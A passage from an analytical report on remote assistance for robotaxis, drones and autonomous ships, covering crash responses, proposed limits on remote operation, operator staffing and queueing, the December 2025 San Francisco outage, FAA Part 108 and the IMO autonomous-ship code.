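The human response was also poor. According to Koopman, there is no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the operators clearly knew the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

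The Waymo crash in Santa Monica went differently, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car queueing near her school and ran across the street from between two vehicles. An empty Waymo car going 17 miles an hour braked but struck her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The agent in Michigan called 911 before directing the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

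Koopman recommends this order, in which a person assesses the crash before the car moves. But the two crashes aren't a fair comparison of the companies' designs, because nobody was under the car in Santa Monica. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and it does not explain in its account how the agent checked that the way was clear or whether the car would have moved without the agent.

Waymo's reply to Senator Markey makes that last question important. Less than four weeks after the crash, the company wrote that an alert asking an operator to confirm a collision should arrive in about 100 milliseconds, and that the ADS is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". Pulling over without confirmation is sensible after a scraped bumper on a freeway. After a collision with a person, though, it is safe only if the car can establish that nobody is underneath or beside it, and Waymo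 didn't mention such a check in the letter. A better rule would let a car clear the lane on its own only when it has good evidence that it hit an object or another vehicle. If it might have hit a person, or has lost track of one nearby, it should stay where it is until somebody has looked.

### A proposed limit on remote operation

The Cruise car's ADS was designed for the street it was on. In May 2026, Brettin and colleagues asked what happens when a remote operator takes a vehicle somewhere its ADS was not designed to go. In their example, an ADS reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls an operator, who starts guiding the car through. The connection fails halfway, leaving the ADS without help in a place it was not designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

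Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee the connection, because it depends on masts and network traffic that the vehicle's maker doesn't control.
2. The vehicle must therefore be able to reach a minimal risk condition without it.
3. Outside its operational design domain, the ADS can't be relied on to do that.
4. So remote operation should be allowed only where some system on board, either the ADS or a separate fallback, is designed to bring the vehicle to an adequate minimal risk condition.

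These limits would form a second operational design domain, for remote operation. For instance, the ADS might handle a motorway in dry weather, while a remote operator could continue in rain because the fallback system can still stop the car safely. If neither the ADS nor the fallback system could handle snow, the vehicle would not be allowed to operate in it. Brettin and colleagues apply these limits to remote assistance as well as remote driving.

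The first two steps are sound. Backup networks make lost connections rarer, but a safety case that depends on a perfect connection will fail. The proposal would also make the connection less critical, because once the car can stop safely without an operator, losing the connection mainly affects the reliability of the service.

The third step is more debatable for assistance, because a car that cannot continue may still be able to stop. Brettin and colleagues doubt that an ADS can be inside its domain if it needs help. But a robotaxi waiting behind a double-parked van can be well inside its domain, and if it loses contact with the operator, it stays safely where it is. Most of the assistance the companies describe is of this kind and would already satisfy the limit. The proposal matters most for remote driving and for advice that takes a vehicle outside its domain.

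A fallback that can stop the car safely without any driver is expensive to build for difficult conditions. Brettin and colleagues concede that such a fallback "is in fact an SAE Level 4 system", and companies often turn to remote operation to avoid building one for those conditions. A fallback that only has to stop should be easier to build than one that has to complete the trip, especially if the speed limit is low. Straight-line braking might be adequate at walking pace in a closed lane, but the simulations of rear-end collisions are evidence against using it on a busy road. A regulator could therefore accept a simple fallback with a strict speed limit and require a more capable one for faster driving.

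The word "adequate" in the fourth step is also vague. Brettin and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition can still carry an unacceptable risk, so a vehicle that can always reach one might still stop on a blind bend. The limit also works only if the vehicle or the operator detects when conditions fall outside it. Brettin and colleagues suggest there may be exceptions, such as moving a passenger out of immediate danger, but leave these for further study.

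The paper is a preprint and reports no test of the scheme. One of its four authors, Hans, is from the remote driving company Vay. According to Brettin and colleagues, a 2025 German regulation on remotely driven vehicles already requires a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but does not specify in detail how the function must work.

### Moving a stranded vehicle at low speed

A car that has stopped safely may still be in a bad place, and two companies have told Senator Markey how a remote operator could move it.

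| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it | Get a stopped car off a high-speed road and fully onto the shoulder |
| Starting condition | 2 miles an hour or less, after other options have failed | Stopped in the lane next to the shoulder |
| Highest speed | 10 miles an hour | 2 miles an hour |
| Steering | The operator controls the car directly | The car moves a short distance at fixed steering angles |
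| Use | "Rare cases"; no figures | Never outside training, as of February 2026 |

Tesla's ADS has to grant the operator access. The software checks the connection and the car's health, and it limits acceleration. The letter is slightly inconsistent about when a takeover can start. According to one answer, the operator can take over at up to 2 miles an hour, but according to another, direct input begins only when the car is stationary. The second version is safer because nobody has to take over a moving car.

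The link is checked before Tesla's software accepts commands, but the connection can fail a second later. Tesla doesn't explain what the car does then, or whether it still brakes for obstacles while a person is driving it remotely. The 10-mile-an-hour limit reduces the harm, but Tesla keeps direct control for cases where everything else has failed, and a car in that state may also have trouble stopping itself safely.

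Waymo's tool gives the operator much less freedom and is slow. If a car had to roll 15 metres to clear the lane, it would need about 17 seconds at 2 miles an hour, and traffic at 65 miles an hour covers nearly 500 metres in that time. So the operator has to judge a long stretch of road behind the car or wait for police to close the lane. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and describes the agent as prompting the car to move. By Shi and colleagues' test, this counts as assistance only if the car's planner still checks the movement. Waymo had used the tool only in training, so there is no public evidence of how well it works beside live traffic.

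### Control by people at the scene

Police officers and firefighters can see things that neither the ADS nor a distant operator can, and the law often gives them authority over traffic. They can try to direct a driverless car by signalling to it, speaking to its operators, or getting in and driving.

Signals work only if the car recognises them. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that classified traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, in tests with a limited set of gestures and controlled conditions. Smoke, darkness or a fire engine in the way could make the results much worse. They also report that an independent review by TÜV SÜD found that some commercial robotaxis now respond to police gestures. A car has to judge both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has authority, and Tandon and colleagues want software to estimate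 its confidence in both judgements.

Speaking to an operator avoids the recognition problem, but it takes time and needs a working link. After the Cruise crash, firefighters and other responders used a voice link in the car to ask operators several hundred miles away in Arizona to immobilise it so they could free the pedestrian safely. If the link had failed, the responders would have needed a way to disable the car themselves.

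Officers in Austin have used the most direct method, taking manual control, to move the Waymo car that blocked an ambulance after the mass shooting and to clear the cars that stopped in severe weather. This works without an operator if the officer can open the door and the car accepts manual control. It also requires someone who knows the procedure and has time to carry it out. San Francisco's transport agency complained that its responders had to follow complex steps to take over a vehicle manually. At a fire or a shooting, even a reliable procedure may be useless if it takes two minutes. Texas is tightening its rules after such cases and will require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

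Passengers have less power. Tesla's riders can ask for help and talk to an operator, and Waymo's senior team deals with riders after an incident. J3016 provides that a Level 4 vehicle stops when its user requests a minimal risk condition, but that the ADS may delay switching off when asked. That difference is sensible, because a passenger who feels ill needs the car to stop soon, but probably doesn't want the ADS to switch off in the middle of a junction.

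### Who prevails, and who has control

No fixed ranking of operator, ADS and responder fits all these cases, because a different party had the crucial information each time. The Cruise operators had seen a collision that the car had misread. In Waymo's cyclist example, the car had detected the danger. Firefighters freeing a trapped person know more than the operator or the car.

Ranking the commands works better. Any of these parties should be able to keep a stationary vehicle still, and it should move only if none of them objects. An operator's command to go would then fail if the ADS detected a cyclist, and an ADS that had hit a person would have to wait for an operator before pulling over. Neither could move the car if a firefighter had told it to stay. If the vehicle is already moving, a command to stop should be binding, but the ADS should normally choose where, since it can detect the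 traffic behind.

This rule has two weaknesses. Anyone who can stop a car can also do it as a prank or to trap a passenger, so a company needs a way to verify responders before they can hold or disable a vehicle for long. The more serious weakness is that a veto can keep a vehicle in danger. If an ADS on a railway crossing won't move because it has detected an obstacle that isn't there, somebody must be able to overrule it. A responder at the car is the best choice, because they can look around and under it. If nobody is there, a remote operator should be able to move the car at walking pace, and any automatic braking that still works reliably should stay enabled unless the braking itself is the fault.

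A handover must also not leave the vehicle with two drivers or none. The safest arrangement is to stop the vehicle first, as in the stricter version of Tesla's rule, and complete the transfer only when the new driver confirms it. Without confirmation, the vehicle stays where it is. Similarly, when a connection returns after a break, an earlier "go" command should lapse, and the operator should have to look again and send a new one.

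Handing control back needs as much care. Brettin and colleagues would return a vehicle to its ADS only inside the ADS's operational design domain, for example at the far end of the construction site. The ADS should also determine its position again, particularly after a police officer has moved the car. The Cruise car misidentified its lane even though nobody else had been driving it.

Each party also needs to know who is in control. An operator who wrongly believes that the ADS will brake for pedestrians may drive less carefully, so the screen should show which automatic protections are active as well as who is steering. People outside the car need a signal too. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that San Francisco police stopped in 2022 because it had no headlights on at night. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward, then stopped again with its hazard lights flashing.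 The officer had no obvious way to tell whether it was waiting for permission or about to leave. A light or spoken message could show that the car will stay until someone releases it. A firefighter who has to reach under the car also needs a physical way to cut power to the wheels, because the same software that might move the car by mistake would produce the message.

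## How many vehicles one operator can support

If a car must stay still until a person has looked, an operator has to be available. Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet has since grown to over 3,800, according to Jalopnik in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, though Jalopnik mistakes the 70 agents on duty for Waymo's whole remote staff. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes nearly 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

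The ratio of vehicles to agents means little by itself. One agent could easily look after 43 vehicles that each sent a short request once a day, but not if each sent one every five minutes. Whether a vehicle gets help in time depends on how often vehicles send requests, how long an agent takes to handle one, how long a vehicle can safely wait, and how many vehicles need help at the same moment.

### A worked example

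The average number of busy agents is a simple product:

busy agents = requests per second × seconds per request

Waymo publishes neither figure, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose that all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, that each sends a request needing an agent's answer every 30 minutes, and that each answer takes 20 seconds. About 1.67 requests then arrive every second and keep 33 of the 70 agents busy. Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

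| Change | Requests per second | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 33 |
| A second agent checks one answer in ten | 1.67 | 37 |
| Each request takes 60 seconds | 1.67 | 100 |
| Requests double | 3.33 | 67 |
| Requests triple | 5 | 100 |

The company has 43 vehicles per agent in every row. When requests double, the 70 agents can still handle them, but more than half of the cars have to wait because requests arrive at random. On the usual queueing assumptions, those cars wait only about six seconds on average.

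In this example, the agents can keep up with requests at up to 2.1 times the normal rate. When requests triple, five arrive every second and the agents can answer only 3.5. The backlog grows by 1.5 requests a second, so after ten minutes 900 are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits more than four minutes. Even if requests then returned to normal immediately, the agents would need another eight minutes to clear the queue.

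This calculation slightly overestimates the backlog, because a car that is already waiting doesn't usually send a second request. If waiting cars send no further requests, the queue reaches a little over 500 cars after ten minutes and levels off at about 830. At that level, the wait is still about four minutes, and more than a quarter of the fleet is stopped.

A larger pool of agents also shortens waits, even when the ratio of vehicles to agents stays the same. A company with one agent and 43 vehicles would match Waymo's ratio, but under the original assumptions nearly half of its requests would arrive while the agent was busy, and those cars would wait 38 seconds on average. With 70 agents, at least one is almost always free. Waymo loses part of this advantage because it sends each request only to agents with the right certification, which divides the 70 into smaller, overlapping groups.

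### Research on fleet size and workload

Published staffing estimates vary widely, mostly because they use different inputs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate of how many operators would be needed if automated systems did all the driving in the United States. He assumed that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours and that each case takes five minutes, and arrived at 19,072 operators working in shifts. At those rates, one operator working without pause could serve 4,764 vehicles, compared with 90 in the example above.

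Goodall based his figure of 397 hours on how often Waymo's ADS disengaged in California in 2018. Disengagements are a poor substitute for requests, since Waymo's cars now send requests even when they could confidently proceed. His total is therefore probably too low for a service that works like Waymo's, although the real number would be closer to it if the cars sent fewer requests per mile.

Remote driving needs far more people, because an operator can drive only one vehicle at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated a trucking operation that normally employed 250 drivers. Delays rose steeply once there were fewer than 0.6 remote drivers per truck, or more than about 1.7 trucks per driver. Despite the delays, the operation gained more overall with 0.5 drivers per truck than with 0.6. A freight company can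 reasonably accept longer delays for a larger overall gain when they affect only its own business, but when a robotaxi waits in a traffic lane, much of the delay falls on other road users.

A queueing formula also leaves out any effect of load on how well agents work. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Introducing ROADS*, with 23 participants who guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. One to four vehicles sent requests at once, and participants had 120 seconds to handle them all. They used three methods: choosing among paths the software offered, placing waypoints, and dragging out a trajectory with the mouse.

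Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse when they did, and four at once had already proved highly demanding in pilot tests. They preferred choosing among paths, and resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw a trajectory, partly because drawing took more inputs. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs per vehicle to choose paths, seven to place waypoints and ten to draw trajectories. Better tools can therefore help a team resolve more requests, as extra staff would.

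The experiment can't show how many vehicles one operator can safely support, because the participants had no background in the industry, practised only briefly and worked without network delay. Waymo's agents also take one request at a time. But if a company responds to a long queue by giving each agent several vehicles at once, these results suggest that answers will get worse on average just when the scenes are hardest.

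Most simple staffing estimates assume that vehicles run into trouble independently of one another. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) dropped that assumption and calculated the chance that a support centre exceeds its capacity when requests arrive in batches. In their scheme, software simulates several possible futures for one vehicle and sends them to many operators at once, so that an answer is ready whichever future occurs. They concluded that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. They noted that disasters also produce large batches of requests, as happened soon afterwards in San Francisco.

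### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and wait for the answer. This is an important exception, because Waymo usually says that the ADS resolves most of its questions before anyone replies.

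Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The cars handled dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

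Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle met the commission's definition of one that "cannot proceed" without outside help. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that the count includes stops for congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic as well as stops at dark signals.

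The robotaxis stalled roughly 1,500 times, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly wrote that over 1,500 vehicles had stalled. Its account of a March 2026 hearing gives a better idea of the harm. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo has not publicly disclosed how long the cars waited for agents. The commission asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations beyond the 120-second threshold, and at the hearing the company declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. The 53-minute wait cited at the hearing was the time a city employee spent on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city called that line 31 times. State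 law requires an answer within 30 seconds, according to Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. The same event therefore overloaded both the service that helped the cars and the hotline through which Waymo could have learned which cars to move first.

The number of confirmations doesn't fully explain the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If an agent had spent 20 seconds on each crossing, the total would have been about 39 hours of work, or one hour for 39 agents. Perhaps each confirmation took much longer than 20 seconds, or only a few agents had the right certification, or the gridlock produced many other kinds of request. Hiring more agents would help in all three cases, but depending on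 the cause, faster tools or wider certification might be much cheaper.

Gridlock can also spread, because a stationary car blocks others, which then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent, as Waymo's normally does. Somebody therefore needs to look at the whole street as well as help individual vehicles.

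Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, because the cars had crossed dark junctions for hours before the human operators fell behind. But the confirmation requests were also a design choice. Waymo had introduced them out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

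To deal with the overload, the company has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more junctions without requesting assistance. Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved training for its hotline staff and set up a way to rank operational problems by urgency, but it would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

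Marking a region reduces the queue by removing a human check. This may be just as safe if agents nearly always told the cars to go, but Waymo has not published how often they told one to wait. Marking a region also means that one employee decides for hundreds of cars, so a mistake could affect many more cars than one agent's wrong answer about one junction.

A company can also limit the number of cars to what its staff can support. Zoox wrote to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more operators or transfer sessions to another centre. A company has to reduce the number of cars early, because those already carrying passengers still have to get through the affected area. Waymo told the hearing that it did not cancel trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. In the worked example,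 the company would need enough spare agents to cover the period from the first alert until most of the cars were off the road.

### Shifts, breaks and training

Agents can keep up with a queue of requests only if they are alert and know the work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no federal standards govern remote assistance, and the seven companies' rules differ widely.

| Company | Working hours | Breaks | Training |
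|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four a week | Lunch and other breaks of unstated length | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and a skills assessment |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work a day | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, and 30 for lunch | Multi-day boot camp, simulations and supervised work with live vehicles |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | About 60 days, then regular refreshers |
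| Nuro | Not given | Not given | A qualification programme of unstated length |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, and 30 for lunch | Classroom and driving lessons, then simulated cases |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts | Agents may log out when tired | A certificate for each type of request, and recertification every six months |
| Zoox | Not given | "Regular" breaks and lunch | Extra training when the tools or service area change |

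Aurora's shifts are the longest, but its specialists work about 42 hours a week on average, close to a normal working week. Long shifts also mean fewer handovers. Whether they are safe depends partly on workload, because specialists will tire if they answer difficult requests all night and may struggle to stay attentive if requests come hours apart. Interiano describes fatigue training, time off for fatigue and a rule against punishing people who report it, but gives no error rates. Comparing mistakes in the second and eleventh hours of a shift would provide much better evidence of safety than the shift's length.

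May Mobility makes breaks compulsory, so an agent doesn't have to notice their own tiredness. Waymo instead lets agents log out whenever they need to, and its software immediately stops assigning them work. This is more flexible, and Waymo's interactions are short enough that an agent rarely has to abandon one. But voluntary breaks are likely to work least well during a surge, because a tired agent who logs out leaves more work for colleagues, and Waymo measures its agents partly by handling time.

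Breaks also reduce capacity. At May Mobility's rate of breaks, an agent is available for about 84% of the working day. If Waymo's 70 agents on duty included people on breaks at that rate, only about 59 would be available to answer requests, and in the worked example they could handle 2.9 requests a second instead of 3.5. A company that publishes a staffing figure should therefore say whether it counts people on breaks.

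Waymo's requirement that agents recertify every six months is the clearest rule on keeping skills current, and it suits software that changes often. Recertification may not prepare agents for an event like the outage, because an agent can pass a test on single requests without having worked through a long queue of them. Waymo already trains agents on playbacks of real events, so it could replay the evening of 20 December to a full shift in real time and measure how much faster the agents answer and how many more mistakes they make.

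### The dispute over request rates

All seven companies withheld their request rates. Senator Markey's office argues that the public needs these rates to judge the companies' claims about autonomy, since cars that frequently need an operator's guidance "still rely heavily on human intervention". Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

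Waymo says that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its ADS and that publishing it would show competitors how fast its engineering is progressing. But Waymo also explains in its letter to Senator Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff, so the number is material to whether the service can keep running, regardless of what it reveals about the driving software.

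The published figures rule out the suspicion that remote workers secretly drive Waymo's cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of about 42 million seconds a week. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles in that time, so agents can spend at most about 11 seconds per mile on average. That is far too little to drive the car, but enough to give a 20-second answer every two miles. A car that needed help that often would be much less independent than Waymo's advertising suggests. Nothing published shows how much time agents actually spend per mile.

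Three sets of figures would go a long way towards settling the argument:

- *Dependence.* How many times per 1,000 miles an agent's answer changes what the car does, or releases a car that would otherwise have stayed where it was.
- *Capacity.* How many requests agents answer per vehicle-hour, how long they take, and how many agents hold the certificate for each type.
- *Waiting.* The median, the 99th percentile and the longest wait in the busiest hour of each month, because a monthly average would hide an evening like 20 December.

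Dependence is the figure relevant to Markey's claim about autonomy, and it is also the hardest to measure. Waymo told the commission that only an expert's review of each stop can establish for certain whether the car needed help. That is a fair point, but the company could take a random sample of stops and simulate each one without the agent's answer, to find out whether the car would have got through and how long it would have taken.

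May Mobility objects that companies measure requests differently. A regulator could address this by setting standard definitions of a request that needed an answer and of a wait. It could also protect trade secrets by keeping the detailed figures confidential and publishing only totals, perhaps after a delay. Small companies would have more reason to object, because even a total could reveal how a handful of cars performed.

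Waymo's conduct suggests that some disclosure is tolerable. It claimed confidentiality for its stoppage figures at a conference with the commission on 9 January 2026, but voluntarily published the 1,593 stops three weeks later. It said this did not waive its confidentiality claim over similar figures in its quarterly reports.

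## Drones, ships and delivery robots

The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco blocked streets, but they could stay where they were until help came. A drone that stops in mid-air keeps draining its battery, a ship that stops its engine drifts, and a household robot that switches off while carrying a pan of boiling water may drop it. Someone has to decide in advance what such machines will do instead of stopping, and that decision affects what a remote operator still has to do.

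### Who supervises a drone

Under existing American rules, a company needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones routinely beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, would replace the waivers with standing rules called Part 108. These would cover deliveries, crop spraying, surveying and similar work at or below 400 feet.

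The proposed Part 108 rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since July. The transport department's chief of staff, quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, said what the public had already seen was "very much what's coming". The proposal is therefore the best available guide to the final rules, though details may change.

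The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two new jobs. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a summary by a training company, a coordinator needs five hours of supervised experience on the aircraft model and another five every 12 months. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 a week, with at least ten hours of continuous rest in every 24. The 14-hour limit is longer than any shift the seven companies described to Senator Markey, but remote assistants for robotaxis have no legal limit.

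Under the proposal, the coordinator would give the drone high-level commands for its automation to carry out, rather than fly it by hand. The FAA calls this simplified user interaction. In the terms used for road vehicles, it is mostly remote intervention. Many operators object that the rule would remove human intervention as a backstop and ground operations that depend on skilled pilots, according to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's review of the public comments.

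How well a remote pilot could prevent a collision depends on the time available. A drone flying at 25 metres a second and a light aircraft approaching head-on at 50 would close a one-kilometre gap in about 13 seconds. In the experiments on road traffic, people took 7 to 20 seconds just to reconstruct the layout of a scene, so a coordinator watching several drones can't be the main protection against a collision. The drone has to avoid the aircraft by itself, whether or not a pilot is available.

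The objection is stronger when one pilot watches one drone throughout a slow flight, such as a bridge inspection. That pilot is already following the scene and may notice if a faulty sensor causes the drone to move towards a girder. A rule could allow manual control for such flights without requiring it for a delivery fleet.

DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot because it is concerned about both accountability and safety. At a minimum, it wants the FAA to rename the coordinator a "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and adopt the training standard used for staff in air ambulance helicopter control centres. Those staff don't fly the helicopters, so in proposing this fallback DroneUp concedes that a person can have a demanding safety job without touching the controls. The fallback is a better answer to the five-hour training minimum than restoring manual control.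 Five hours may be enough to learn a simple interface, but it is hardly enough to see many of the failures that would make a coordinator necessary.

### What the coordinator can see

Coordinators depend on electronic signals to know what else is in the air. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and under the proposal every drone would have to receive those broadcasts and give way to the aircraft sending them. Aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to the drone, except, as Pilot Institute explains, near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

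The drone itself, however, is not allowed to broadcast ADS-B. Balloonists, crop-spraying pilots and others told the FAA that this creates a "one-way visibility gap", a phrase DLA Piper quotes from the debate. When the crewed aircraft has no transmitter, its pilot has to spot a small drone by eye, and the aircraft may not appear on the coordinator's screen. The proposal requires drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the highest of its five population categories, which covers areas within half a mile of a group of at least 2,500 people.

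In January 2026 the FAA reopened the public comment period on these provisions. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. DroneUp's solution is to require all crewed aircraft to carry an electronic transmitter. This would help unless a transmitter failed, but the cost would fall on pilots who gain nothing from drone deliveries.

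### When a drone loses contact

The FAA's proposal would require operators to show that they have adequate radio coverage and a procedure for when they lose it. It would also ban the unlicensed radio links that consumer devices use near groups of ten or more people. This should make lost connections rarer where a falling drone could hurt someone.

A drone that has lost contact can hold its position, return or land. Holding gives the link time to recover, but only for as long as the battery allows:

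holding time = endurance − time out − time back − reserve

A delivery drone might be able to fly for 25 minutes at 20 metres a second, with five of those minutes kept in reserve. If it flies to a point 8 kilometres from its base in still air, it needs 6 minutes 40 seconds each way, which leaves 6 minutes 40 seconds for holding. If it flies out with a 10-metre-a-second tailwind and has to return against it, the trip back takes more than 13 minutes, and it can hold for only about two. The software has to turn the drone round by then, even though waiting still looks safe, or the drone will have to use its reserve to get home.

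Returning can also cause problems, because other operators have planned their flights around the route the drone has abandoned. Part 108 would require companies to share each drone's planned flight as a series of airspace blocks with start and end times. A drone that holds for six minutes may still be in a block after that block's end time. The plan should include the drone's holding area and return route from the start.

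Landing at once is the quickest way to end the flight, but the drone needs clear ground. It would be lost if it came down in a reservoir, and could injure a child if it came down in a school playground. A coordinator can choose safe landing places far better before take-off, when there is time to study the route, than in the last minute of a failing flight.

European rules make more of this planning explicit. The European Union's drone regulation, which has applied since the end of 2020, keeps the role of remote pilot. For most flights beyond visual line of sight, the operator must assess the risks and get authorisation from a national authority. Under the usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, the operator scores the danger on the ground separately from the danger in the air. The operator must also set aside a contingency volume around the intended flight path, where the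 drone can carry out its lost-link procedure, and a buffer on the ground beneath.

The European method gives operators credit for precautions such as parachutes and controlled access to the ground below. American commenters asked for the same, complaining that the FAA's proposal bases risk on population density and gives too little weight to fences and parachutes. But the European method also requires a more individual assessment of each kind of operation. American operators would still face some individual assessment, since the FAA would have to approve every area where they fly.

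The FAA would also require operators to report lost communications, unplanned landings and any loss of control. Robotaxi companies withheld comparable figures from Senator Markey. The drone reports might not be public, but they would let the FAA notice if one model loses its connection far more often than the rest.

### How many drones one coordinator may supervise

Part 108 would limit a company with a delivery permit to 100 drones and one with a survey permit to 25. A company that wants more would generally need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny. These limits apply to the company as a whole and don't determine how many coordinators it must employ. The manufacturer would have to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in the manual, and the FAA would judge case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once.

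A manufacturer knows how often its drones need help, but not which events in a particular town will affect all of them at once. Suppose one coordinator has 20 drones in the air when a storm closes the landing site. If each drone needs a separate 30-second decision, the coordinator will take ten minutes to handle them all. If the drones can hold for only 6 minutes 40 seconds, the last seven will have to act before they get a decision. One coordinator for 20 drones is therefore safe only if every drone has a fallback that needs no answer. It would also help if the coordinator could divert the whole group with one command, but a mistaken command could send all 20 drones to the wrong place, so it should be checked a second time if there is time.

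### Ships and the absent master

A ship's crew usually has longer to act. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each, from 12 nautical miles apart, will meet in 24 minutes. If a signal's round trip through a high-orbit satellite takes half a second, a ship at that speed moves about 4 metres in that time, a small fraction of its length. Latency that would make remote driving dangerous in traffic therefore hardly matters on the open sea. The main difficulty is that ships respond slowly, so a wrong command may be impossible to undo.

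The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships at a meeting from 13 to 22 May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, but is voluntary for governments. IMO expects to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) instead gave 2028 as the earliest the code could become mandatory.

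The resolution introducing IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* urges governments to facilitate these ships if the ships comply with the code and any additional measures needed in each government's jurisdiction. A ship that satisfies the country whose flag it flies may therefore have to meet further conditions before entering a foreign port.

Under the code, people may monitor or control a ship from a remote operations centre. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. This is clearer than the arrangement for robotaxis, where responsibility may lie with an agent, a supervisor or an engineer. But the master of a conventional ship can reach the bridge quickly if the officer on watch sees something worrying at night, while the master of an uncrewed ship might be at home.

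IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that delegates at the May meeting decided the code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage". They also kept the code's provisions on training and watchkeeping general, with guidance to follow during a trial period that IMO calls the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards after that. One delegation argued that nobody yet had enough experience of remote operations centres to decide whether such a centre could count as an extension of the ship's bridge, which affects who must be on watch and where. A Saudi proposal to add rules on how people and automation interact was also deferred to the trial period.

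Waiting is reasonable, since a detailed rule written now would be based on experience with very few ships. But companies will settle into their own staffing and screen design practices before there is a standard, and these may be expensive to change in 2032.

### What a ship's operator sees and can command

The collision rules at sea are written for a lookout who can hear as well as see. Ships signal their intentions with horns, lights and shapes, and call each other by radio. The last draft before adoption required a ship's navigation system to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation", The Maritime Executive reported in May. It did not specifically require the system to interpret sounds or radio calls, which most such systems can't do. A person ashore could answer a radio call if the ship relays it and they are listening to that ship when the call comes in.

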